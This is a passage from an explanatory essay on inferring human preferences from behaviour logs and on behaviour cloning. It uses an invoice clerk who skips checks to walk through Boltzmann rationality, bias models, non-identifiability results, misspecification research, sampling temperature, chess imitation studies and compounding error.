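| A false belief about wrong invoices | 12.6 | Yes |

The exact figures come from numbers invented for the example, but they show how much the results depend on the developer's choice of model. The developer can't make that choice from a count of skips and checks alone.

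**Short-sightedness.** The clerk spends the 4 minutes now, while a wrong payment might come to light a month later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 0.1, a benefit 30 days away counts for a quarter of its value. A check worth 12.6 minutes then feels worth about 3.2, less than the 4 it takes, so the clerk tends to skip it.

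A month before the invoice arrives, the same clerk may sincerely plan to do the check, because the 4 minutes of work then count as 1 and the benefit, 60 days away, counts as 1.8. The preference reverses only when the invoice arrives. Economists and psychologists call this reversal time inconsistency.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated person sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Someone who foresaw the temptation would take a longer route. In another example, a person eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts, but their model, which includes it, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, despite choosing the donut shop more often.

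These inferences rely on more than a count of meals. An invoice log could contain comparable clues, such as a clerk setting invoices aside to check later and then approving them unread, or asking for a setting that blocks approval until the order is open. A log of only the final approvals would omit these clues.

**False beliefs.** The value of the check is the probability that an invoice is wrong multiplied by the harm the check would prevent. If the clerk thinks 1 invoice in 100 is wrong when 4 in 100 are, the clerk will undervalue the check by a factor of four, even if they care enough about wrong payments. People who skip a check don't find out what it would have caught, so such beliefs can last. Chan and colleagues model optimism similarly, by having the simulated person overestimate the probability of good outcomes.

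This explanation is fairly encouraging for developers. If they can infer how much the clerk minds a wrong payment, they can give the agent the true error rate, and it will check more often than the clerk did. But they need to find out what the clerk believed the error rate was, and the log doesn't record that.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies false beliefs that come from poor memory. Its simulated person makes sensible decisions based on a faulty memory of earlier events, like a clerk who approves a price from memory after it has changed. In a simple maze, the method needed fewer than 100 actions to estimate how fast the person forgot. The researchers had given it the layout of the maze and the general form of the forgetting, which was a large advantage over anyone studying a real clerk. When the method identifies a memory problem, an assistant could show the clerk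 the current price and leave the decision to the clerk.

**Limited attention and habit.** Thinking about each invoice takes effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an argument by Ortega and Braun in which β represents how much energy a person can spend on finding the best action. The usual Boltzmann formula follows if the person starts with no leaning towards any action.

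A clerk who has approved thousands of invoices does have a leaning. If the clerk is 90% inclined to approve an invoice unread before thinking about it, the odds of skipping the check become 9 × exp(β(4 − V)). These odds equal 2.33 only if the check is worth more than 4 minutes. So a clerk can skip most checks even when the brief thought they give each invoice favours checking it.

**A private reward.** The clerk may be choosing perfectly well but pursuing something the company doesn't want. Suppose the company pays a bonus for clearing invoices quickly, and opening the order reduces the clerk's bonus by an amount worth 3 minutes. With that loss included, the check takes the equivalent of 7 minutes, and a 70% skip rate implies that it is worth 6.2 minutes. The nurses who marked late medicines as "delayed" to avoid looking slow were also protecting their own interests.

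Better inference doesn't solve this problem. A method that recovered the clerk's aims exactly would also recover the wish for a bonus, and an agent that inherited that wish would hurry for no reason. Someone has to decide which of the clerk's aims the agent should take on.

### When reliability varies

Developers can also let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the situation, so the clerk can be more careful in the morning than just before lunch. Other researchers have varied β by the demonstrator's expertise or by the kind of feedback people give.

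This model describes carelessness better, but it can't explain a shortcut as a mistake if people take it more than half the time. If the check is worth 6 minutes and takes 4, a clerk with β = 1 skips it 12% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 skips it 45% of the time. Lower reliability moves the rate towards 50% but never past it. Among the Dutch nurses, the workaround rate was 45% on quieter wards and 85% on busier ones. If we treat this as a choice between following the procedure and not, falling reliability alone can't explain the rise. Something else must have changed, most likely the value of the nurses' time, because 4 minutes matter more when other patients are waiting.

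Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each judgement so that a model could learn correct answers even when most judgements were biased. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's choices between two answers. Their simulated people preferred an answer containing a reasoning error to the correct one three times out of four. With the same β for every choice, the trained model answered correctly 1.8% of the time. The team then had a second language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the choices that seemed biased. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training.

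The method works because β now depends on what the person chose as well as on the situation. In the invoice log, each of the 700 skips counts a tenth as much as an opened order, so the skips have a total weight of 70, against 300 for the opened orders. The estimated value of the check then exceeds the effort it takes. But this weighting requires a person or model to have already identified skipping as bad. For the kinds of bias that the second model identified less than 55% of the time, little better than guessing, accuracy improved by no more than one percentage point.

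### Habits that stay the same

People repeat their choices, but the standard Boltzmann model treats each of the clerk's 700 skips as a separate decision with its own random error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the developer already knows that the person only wants to get there quickly, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day. If the developer is trying to infer what the person wants, the same four walks look like evidence that the person likes route A.

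Laidlaw and Dragan assume that people choose a policy, in effect a set of habits, and then stick to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following it. A person is more likely to choose a good policy than a bad one, but may still settle on a mediocre one and follow it every day. After a few observations of the person taking route A, the model predicts that they will take it again, and this prediction doesn't require the assumption that they enjoy the longer walk.

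The researchers tested this on people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare soup together. Their model predicted the players' actions far better than the Boltzmann model did, and about as well as behaviour cloning trained on much more data. However, the researchers knew the aim of the game in advance, and only hoped that the approach would improve inference of unknown aims.

For the invoice log, this approach allows for a clerk who always skips checking the order for regular suppliers, even though the check is worth more than 4 minutes. It is less plausible that ten clerks would each develop the same bad habit independently, because the model makes good policies more likely. If they picked it up from one another, a developer may learn little more from their ten sets of traces than from one. J(π) also adds up the loss from a habit over many invoices, so with a high β the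 model can make a harmful habit seem nearly as improbable as the standard model does.

### When the demonstrator is a language model

Companies may also train agents on traces from earlier agents, which have faults of their own. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) add four faults to the Boltzmann model. The agent may give less weight to later outcomes, look only one step ahead, repeat its previous action or occasionally choose at random. They estimate the strength of these faults together with the agent's preferences, so that they don't automatically treat a mistake as a preference.

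One study tested three language models in games where players divide money and affect a shared environment. Written instructions told the models what to care about, in 24 different combinations. The inferred preferences matched the instructed ones well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game. Smaller differences showed up less clearly. Instructions meant to give money a weight of one third or one half led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. If this carried over to invoices, a developer could tell an agent that cares about wrong payments from one that doesn't, but perhaps not an agent that considers a check worth 3 minutes from one that considers it worth 5.

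Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave the other player's money roughly as much weight as their own in standard preference tests, where each question is a one-off choice, but almost no weight in the games. The tests therefore could not settle whether an agent contributed little in a game because it gave little weight to the other player's money or because it failed to look ahead. Abels and colleagues instead estimate a range of combinations of preferences and faults, much as the invoice log allows a range of values for V and β.

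## Why logs alone cannot separate people's goals from their faults

Either of two different clerks could have produced the invoice log. Ana knows exactly what opening a purchase order is worth, while Ben perceives only 16% of its value, perhaps because he seldom hears about wrong payments. Both choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and this check takes each of them 4 minutes.

If w is the share of the check's value V that a clerk perceives, the odds of skipping it are exp(4 − wV). A skip rate of 70% requires wV to be about 3.15. Ana perceives the full value, so the check is worth about 3.2 minutes to her. Ben perceives only 16% of the value, so its true value to him is about 20 minutes.

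Suppose again that an agent needs 5 minutes of a colleague's time to do the check. If Ana left the log, the agent should skip the check. If Ben left it, the agent should always check, and every skip wastes about 15 minutes.

A longer log wouldn't help, because Ana and Ben skip the check at the same rate however many invoices they handle. Some changes at work wouldn't help either. Both clerks would skip it 24% of the time if a faster system cut the check to 2 minutes, and 9% of the time if every wrong payment did twice as much harm.

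Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar result for people who learn by trial and error. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own success rate, and an observer sees only the picks. For every user whose bias is to misread outcomes at a fixed rate, there is an unbiased user in a different environment who makes the same sequences of choices with the same probabilities. For example, a clerk who notices 16% of the errors that checking catches behaves like an attentive clerk at a company where checking catches 16% as many.

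### Why any goal can fit

Ana and Ben are only two of the possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's knowledge, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, so p(R) = π.

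Their observer has a much easier job than any real developer. It already knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never came up, and it knows how the environment works. It only has to work out which p and R produced the policy.

Every reward function fits the clerk's actual behaviour, even one that favours losing the company's money. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs what the clerk did. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an agent then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

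Scientists have a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. This preference is called Occam's razor. The second step of the argument asks whether it would help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple:

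| What the clerk wants | How the clerk chooses | What an agent with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows a fixed script | Anything, since all results are equally good |
| To do exactly what they did | Perfectly | Copy every skip |
| To do anything except what they did | As badly as possible | Open the orders the clerk skipped and skip the ones the clerk opened |

The three explanations in the table are close to the shortest possible. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the clerk's policy, since a program can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, and these three add only a line or two of code to that description.

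Suppose a clerk wants to avoid wrong payments and is fairly good at it. The same behaviour fits a clerk who wants to make wrong payments and is correspondingly bad at it. The second explanation adds only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner, so preferring the simpler explanation barely helps to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

In the third step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases has to include how large they are. For instance, it would have to cover the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, so choosing one account takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

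This is the weakest step. An account of a person's goals and biases could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, just as the laws of physics are complicated but much shorter than a list of everything that happens. If so, the sensible explanation might be shorter than the three in the table. The difference would be at most a short piece of code, but if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a 20-bit difference makes the sensible one about a million times as likely. The version with two minus signs would still be much closer to it in probability.

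Other definitions of simplicity don't clearly do better. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length and found that absurd explanations still did well. Limiting the complexity of the goal alone or of the planner alone fails because each explanation in the table has one very simple part.

### Wrong assumptions that do little harm

In practice, developers assume a single planner, usually Boltzmann's, and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in this assumption matter when the observer has unlimited data. They count a mistake as harmless if the inferred reward function still has the same best policy as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

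A wrong value of β is harmless even by the stricter standard. Suppose Ana's β is 1 but a developer assumes it is 0.25. If opening the order is actually 0.85 minutes worse than skipping it, the developer infers that it is 3.4 minutes worse. The developer gets the size of the difference wrong but still correctly ranks skipping above opening.

This guarantee holds only for the conditions in which the clerk worked. An agent that can do the check in 1 minute should open the order if V is 3.2. But a developer who assumes the wrong β would infer that V is 0.6, and at that value the agent should not open it. Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard models guarantees the right answer in a changed environment, even if the model of the person is correct. This is a problem for office agents, whose main advantage is often that they work faster than people.

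By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates many more mistakes. It correctly identifies the best policy for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. That includes a clerk who picks the best action nine times in ten and otherwise chooses at random, but not Ben, who usually does the worse thing. A model that assumes people always choose perfectly is much riskier, because it tolerates no mistakes by either standard.

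### Wrong assumptions that mislead

A discount rate is the rate at which a benefit loses value to a person who has to wait for it. Assuming the wrong rate can change which policy looks best. Suppose wrong payments come to light after 30 days, and Ben values a benefit 6% less for each day of waiting. He then values a benefit 30 days away at about 16% of its full value. A developer who assumes that Ben doesn't discount at all will infer that the check is worth 3.2 minutes instead of 20, and the agent will skip it.

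Wrong assumptions about what a person believes have the same effect. Ben may think that wrong invoices are about a sixth as common as they really are. If the developer assumes Ben knows the true rate, they will again conclude that Ben doesn't much mind wrong payments.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even the tiniest error in the developer's assumptions about the discount rate or the effects of actions can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

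Logs alone cannot separate people's goals from their faults because some rewards cancel out. A reward function might give a clerk 990 points for approving an invoice unread and take away 1,000 points one step later. If the clerk values each step at 99% of the one before, the two amounts cancel exactly, so the clerk's actions can't reveal whether the reward function includes them. At 98%, the later loss counts as only 980 points, leaving a 10-point bonus for not reading. Scaling up both amounts can make that bonus as large as you like.

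No sensible developer would propose such a reward function for a clerk. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting inference to plausible reward functions might remove these cases, as long as the limit doesn't also exclude the true one. Their result shows that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee reliable inference, but not how often the inference goes wrong in practice.

### When a better model gives a better answer

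Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a worst case. When a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, a model of that person can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. To prove this, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. They point out that such a person is very unlikely to exist. The proof also assumes a continuous range of actions, which a clerk choosing between two buttons doesn't have.

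Their second result gives a limit on the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the real person and the model must meet. Roughly, if raising the reward for something has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many natural biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

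The researchers tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour, using models that ranged from a near-perfect player to the imitation itself. The estimate improved as the model became more like the players, with no sudden large errors. This is encouraging, but the unknown goal was a single number, and the researchers already had an accurate model of the players to move towards.

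The two research groups disagree partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits the data best, although several often fit equally well even when the model of the person is correct. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption and call log-concavity "rather opaque". Their own distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, so a clerk who skips 50.1% of the checks and one who skips 49.9% count as having opposite preferences, although neither would lose much by switching.

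Ben's case is consistent with both groups' results. If the check is worth 20 minutes to him, the standard model predicts that he will skip it about once in 6.6 million invoices, but he skips it seven times in ten. That error is so large that a limit proportional to it is very loose. The developer can't see the error from the log, because the same model fits the log perfectly with V = 3.2.

Even a rough idea of what is wrong with Ben's judgement would help. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made inference much worse, but knowing just the type of bias often made it much better. Suppose the developer knows that Ben undervalues the check but guesses that he perceives 30% of its value. The estimate is then 10.5 minutes, which is far too low but still enough to justify 5 minutes of a colleague's time.

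### Information that can break the tie

People guess each other's goals all the time without considering the explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. It seems reasonable to assume that a clerk would like to finish sooner, would rather not pay wrong invoices, and isn't trying to get the opposite of what they want. A developer can build in these assumptions to rule out the explanations in the table. But Ana and Ben are both ordinary people who fit the assumptions, so telling them apart takes information from outside the log.

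Written procedures are the easiest source to obtain. A rule that requires the check suggests that somebody once thought it was worth more than 4 minutes, which favours Ben's explanation. But the rule doesn't show how much more, and it may date from a time when suppliers made more mistakes.

The clerks' stated reasons could help too, but someone would have to compare them with the facts, even if both clerks were honest. Ana might say that the check hardly ever finds anything, and so might Ben, who believes it. The clerks might also answer dishonestly, like the nurse who denied using workarounds that a researcher had watched.

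What a clerk looks at before deciding sometimes reveals more than what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, a poker player who stays in with a strong hand. She may want to win Bob's money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confident play that he has a better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on his manner would show which goal she had. Likewise, a screen recording might show whether a clerk studied the price before approving an invoice or just glanced at the length of the queue.

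Changing the clerks' incentives helps separate their goals from their faults only if the change affects Ana and Ben differently. As the earlier figures show, a faster check or costlier mistakes would change their skip rates equally. Biechy and colleagues found the same limit with an observer that could deliberately make a user's choices fail. The failures exposed users with confirmation bias, who dismissed them and carried on while unbiased users gave up. But they could reveal nothing about users who sometimes overlook a success and never mistake a failure for one, since these users see failures as anyone else does. A company would do better to change what the clerks know, for example by reporting wrong payments to them the same day.

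Outcome labels, such as a record of which payments later turned out to be wrong, give direct evidence of how useful the check is. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out conditions under which such data can reveal that doctors, judges or managers make systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test for them. But outcomes are often missing where they matter most. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, point out that hospitals have test results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, who may differ from the others. Similarly, the invoice log can show what the clerk found in the 300 orders they opened, but not what they would have found in the other 700.

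### Auditing the skipped invoices

The company can fill that gap by picking some of the 700 invoices at random and having someone open the orders. Suppose its accounts show that a wrong payment costs it the equivalent of 500 minutes of a clerk's time, and that the check would prevent it. The check is then worth 500 minutes multiplied by the share of invoices that are wrong, which is about 0.6% if Ana's explanation is correct and about 3.9% if Ben's is.

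If the company audits 500 invoices, it should therefore expect to find about 3 wrong ones under Ana's explanation and about 20 under Ben's. It could decide in advance to accept Ben's explanation if it finds ten or more, and Ana's otherwise. Whichever explanation was true, this rule would give the wrong answer by chance less than 1% of the time. At 4 minutes per invoice, the audit would take about 33 hours, which is probably a small amount of work for a company about to hand the job to an agent.

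Suppose the auditor finds 20 wrong invoices. The company now knows from the invoices, rather than from the clerk's choices, that the check is worth about 20 minutes. It still doesn't know why the clerk, Ben, skipped it. He may not have known that so many invoices were wrong, or he may have known and not cared much about the company's money.

Telling Ben the result would help show whether he hadn't known or hadn't cared. If he hadn't known, he would now think the check was worth 20 minutes and would almost never skip it. If he had known and didn't care, he would keep skipping it 70% of the time, unless he started checking because he thought somebody was watching. In the second case, the standard model would have inferred Ben's goals correctly, and an agent that adopted them would keep paying wrong invoices.

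## When copying removes errors and when it strengthens them

In behaviour cloning, developers train the policy only to predict what Ben did, so they don't have to work out what he wanted. The resulting agent may still skip the check more often or less often than he did, depending on how it turns those predictions into actions.

### Why an exact copy keeps the error rate

During training, the model gives each possible action a probability. It then pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the action the clerk really took. The usual penalty, log-loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is small for an expected action and large for a surprising one. If the clerk skipped 70% of the checks and the model always gives skipping the probability q, its average penalty is

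−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 1.39 for q = 0.99, and it is lowest at exactly q = 0.7. A model that was almost sure the clerk would skip would incur a large loss on the 300 orders the clerk opened.

With enough data, training therefore brings the model's probability of skipping a check close to the clerk's real rate. An agent that picks its actions at random with these probabilities, called sampling at a temperature of 1 (τ = 1), skips 70% of the checks and reproduces the clerk's error.

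*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) judges an imitating agent by how far its results fall short of the demonstrator's, without assuming that the demonstrator did the job well. If workers skip 70% of the checks, an agent that does the same counts as a perfect copy by that standard.

### What a lower temperature does

Developers often lower the temperature to make an agent more predictable. The formula is

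q(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/τ)

Here p(a) is the probability the model learned for action a, and q(a) is the probability that the agent takes it. At τ = 0.5, the agent squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model learned a 70% skip rate, the agent skips 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, of the time. As τ approaches 0, the agent always takes the most likely action.

| Clerk's skip rate | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.2 | τ close to 0 |
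|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 1% | 0% |

The same setting makes a shortcut more common if clerks take it most of the time and removes it if they take it less than half the time.

If the clerk chooses by the Boltzmann formula, lowering τ has the same effect as raising the rationality parameter β. At τ = 0.2, an agent trained on a clerk with β = 1 acts like a clerk with β = 5. This is an improvement if the clerk is Ana, who knows what the check is worth and makes only random mistakes. If the clerk is Ben, the agent follows his misjudgement more consistently than he did and skips 99% of the checks that are really worth 20 minutes each.

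With more than two actions, lowering the temperature favours the most common one, even if it accounts for less than half the cases. Suppose again that the clerk approves unread in four different ways, each 17.5% of the time, and opens the order 30% of the time. If the model treats these as five separate actions, the skip rate falls from 70% to 58% at τ = 0.5 and to 21% at τ = 0.2, and an agent that always takes the likeliest action opens every order. This drop isn't reliable, because it depends on how someone labelled the clicks. A language model writes its actions in small pieces of text and usually applies the temperature to each piece. If all four ways of approving start with the word "approve", that word has a probability of 70%, and lowering the temperature makes the shortcut more likely again.

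### How a copy can beat the people it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a copy can do better than every one of its demonstrators, which they call transcendence:

R(model) > max R(demonstrator i)

R is the average reward over a set of test cases, and the maximum is over all demonstrators. In the basic setting, all demonstrators face the same mix of cases and supply equal shares of the data. The model has unlimited data and fits it exactly.

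At temperature τ = 1, the model cannot outperform its best demonstrator in this setting. Its probabilities are the average of the demonstrators', so its reward is also the average of theirs. If three clerks handle 60%, 70% and 80% of invoices correctly, a model that imitates them handles 70% correctly.

At a low enough temperature, the copy outperforms every demonstrator if and only if a policy that always takes the most likely action would. The proof uses a slightly different temperature formula with the same limit. Always taking the most likely action works like a majority vote, in which a mistake disappears unless it is the most common choice in that situation.

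The vote always works for a single noisy expert who picks an action completely at random with probability ρ and otherwise picks the best one. Suppose an invoice could go to any of ten accounts and ρ is 0.8. The expert picks the right account 28% of the time, including lucky guesses, and each wrong account 8% of the time. A copy that always takes the expert's most likely action therefore always picks the right account, even though the expert is wrong 72% of the time.

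The clerk who skipped 70% of the checks has almost the same error rate, but makes the same error every time. When there are only two actions, half of the noisy expert's random picks are wrong, so its overall error rate can't reach 50%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a shortcut that most people take.

The researchers also proved that a vote works for specialists who each know one kind of case and guess at random on the rest. Suppose ten clerks each know a different type of invoice, and there are four possible accounts. For any invoice, one clerk knows the right account and the other nine spread their guesses evenly across all four, so on average the right account gets 32.5% of the choices and each wrong one gets 22.5%.

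### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the available game points. The team took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without being given the rules, a view of the board or a score for good moves.

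Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three weaker levels. At τ = 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At τ = 1, neither beat its best demonstrators, as the theory predicted.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders. Copying still left many mistakes in place, since the low-temperature model played Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

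The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't beat them at any temperature. The researchers suggest that these players were too alike, and they found less variety in the players' moves than in the weaker groups'. That evidence is indirect, because they could measure variety only in common positions, mainly at the start and end of games. Less variety could also mean that more players had found the good moves.

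An earlier group of chess models, called Maia, shows more directly which mistakes survive. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) describes nine models, each trained on players of a different strength. Each model plays better than the players it was trained on, and the team compares it to a committee whose members average out one another's oddities. But the models still make many human-like mistakes. When a person makes a serious blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. In one example, the models predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. A model that copies these players by always choosing their most likely move makes that mistake every time, even if some of them avoided it.

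Strong players present a different problem, because a model that imitates them can play much worse than they do. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million games and given the players' ratings. When Allie was set to match its opponents and sampled its moves at τ = 1, it performed at 1134 against players rated 1100 but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. Always taking the likeliest move raised the latter figure to 2260, and examining possible continuations before moving raised it to 2528.

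The game records contain the strong players' moves but not the calculations behind them, so a model that only predicts the next move must work without them. An agent that copies the expert clerk's harmless shortcut likewise lacks the reasoning behind it.

### Errors that colleagues share

Voting removes errors only if people make different ones. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using invented facts that a language model couldn't have learned beforehand. They simulated 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and independently chosen errors for the rest. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 were scattered over many wrong ones. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1 (τ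 = 1), its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%.

The team points out that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. If the 80 experts had all believed the same wrong answer, a copy that always gave the most likely answer would have been wrong every time.

Shortcuts in an office are probably more alike than mistakes in chess, because clerks share a reason to take them. Skipping the purchase order saves each clerk 4 minutes, whereas a chess player has no reason to prefer one particular blunder.

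The log can also overrepresent careless clerks. Suppose ten clerks work the same hours, and six always do the check while four never do. If an invoice takes 2 minutes without the check and 6 minutes with it, each careless clerk handles three times as many invoices as a careful one, so the four careless clerks produce two thirds of the log. An agent that always takes the most likely action will skip every check, even though most of the clerks never skipped one. A developer could fix this by giving each clerk equal weight, provided the log still shows who handled each invoice.

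The effect can also help. Abreu and colleagues describe a second way to outperform the demonstrators, skill selection, which works when people produce more of the data on the subjects they know well. Suppose one clerk always handles freight invoices correctly and travel invoices wrongly, while another does the opposite. On an even mix, each would get half right. If each handles 90% of the invoices of the type they understand, a model that copies their combined logs gets 90% right even at τ = 1. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone faces the same mix of cases.

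In the simulations, skill selection brought accuracy close to 100% even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Companies often send difficult invoices to the person who understands them. That should help an agent learn which account to use or which contract clause applies. But it won't help with the purchase order if the freight specialist skips it too.

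A third route, skill generalisation, combines knowledge spread across several people. For example, one clerk may know which contract covers a supplier, while another knows the price limit in that contract. A larger model correctly answered 34% of questions that required this kind of combination, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. An agent might use this ability to work out why a check matters, but the experiment tested facts rather than habits.

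### What the policy has in its input

A model that copies the majority action does so separately in each situation it can distinguish, so adding information to its input can change which action it copies. Suppose the clerks skip 20% of checks on normal days and 90% at month end, when a quarter of the invoices arrive. Overall, they skip 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 90% = 37.5% of checks.

| | Normal days | Month end | All invoices |
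|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20% | 90% | 37.5% |
| Policy without the date, τ = 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Policy without the date, likeliest action | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy with the date, τ = 1 | 20% | 90% | 37.5% |
| Policy with the date, likeliest action | 0% | 100% | 25% |

If a policy always takes the most likely action and isn't given the date, it never skips the check, because clerks open the order more often than they skip it overall. If it is given the date, it learns that clerks usually skip the check at month end, and it skips every check then. Adding the date therefore improves its predictions of what clerks do but makes it worse at checking invoices.

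Its overall rate, 25%, is still lower than the clerks' 37.5%. A developer who measured only the overall rate would conclude that training had reduced use of the shortcut, when it had increased use at month end. The Dutch nurses show the same pattern, since they used workarounds more than half the time only on the busier wards. If we count all workarounds as one choice, a policy that received the number of patients as input and took the most likely action would always follow the procedure on quiet wards and never on busy ones.

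Deleting the date from the training data is an unreliable fix. The model could still infer that it is month end from the length of the queue or the dates on the invoices. Deleting the date also helps only if month end is a small part of the work. If 60% of invoices arrived then, the overall skip rate would be 62%, and the policy without the date would skip every check all month. The model may also need the date for legitimate reasons, such as applying a different approval limit at year end.

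The agent's own earlier actions are usually part of its input too. Suppose seven clerks in ten always skip the check and three always do it, and all ten handle the same number of invoices. A model that has a clerk's last few actions in its input can predict almost perfectly whether the clerk will skip the next check. At τ = 1, an agent using that model skips the first check with 70% probability and then repeats that first choice for the rest of the session. Its average skip rate across sessions matches the clerks', but a company that tested it on one short session could see either an agent that always checks or one that never does.

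### Errors that build up over a task

On long tasks, an agent can perform worse than the clerks it imitates, even if they never took a shortcut. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of doing something no clerk would do, such as opening the wrong supplier's record. If it always recovered at once, it would average half a wrong step per job. But clerks rarely opened the wrong record, so the log has few examples of how to recover. If the agent never recovers, it averages about 11 wrong steps. Doubling the job to 100 steps more than triples that average, to about 37.

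Researchers call this compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives its classic limit. A policy that errs with probability ε in situations the demonstrator encountered can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the same argument to agents that learn to use websites by behaviour cloning.

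Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. Developers let the policy work, ask an expert what to do in each situation the policy reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Recordings of office work don't include these answers, so clerks would have to supply them. DAgger also only teaches the agent to act as the clerks would, so if a clerk would approve an invoice unread, the agent learns to do the same.

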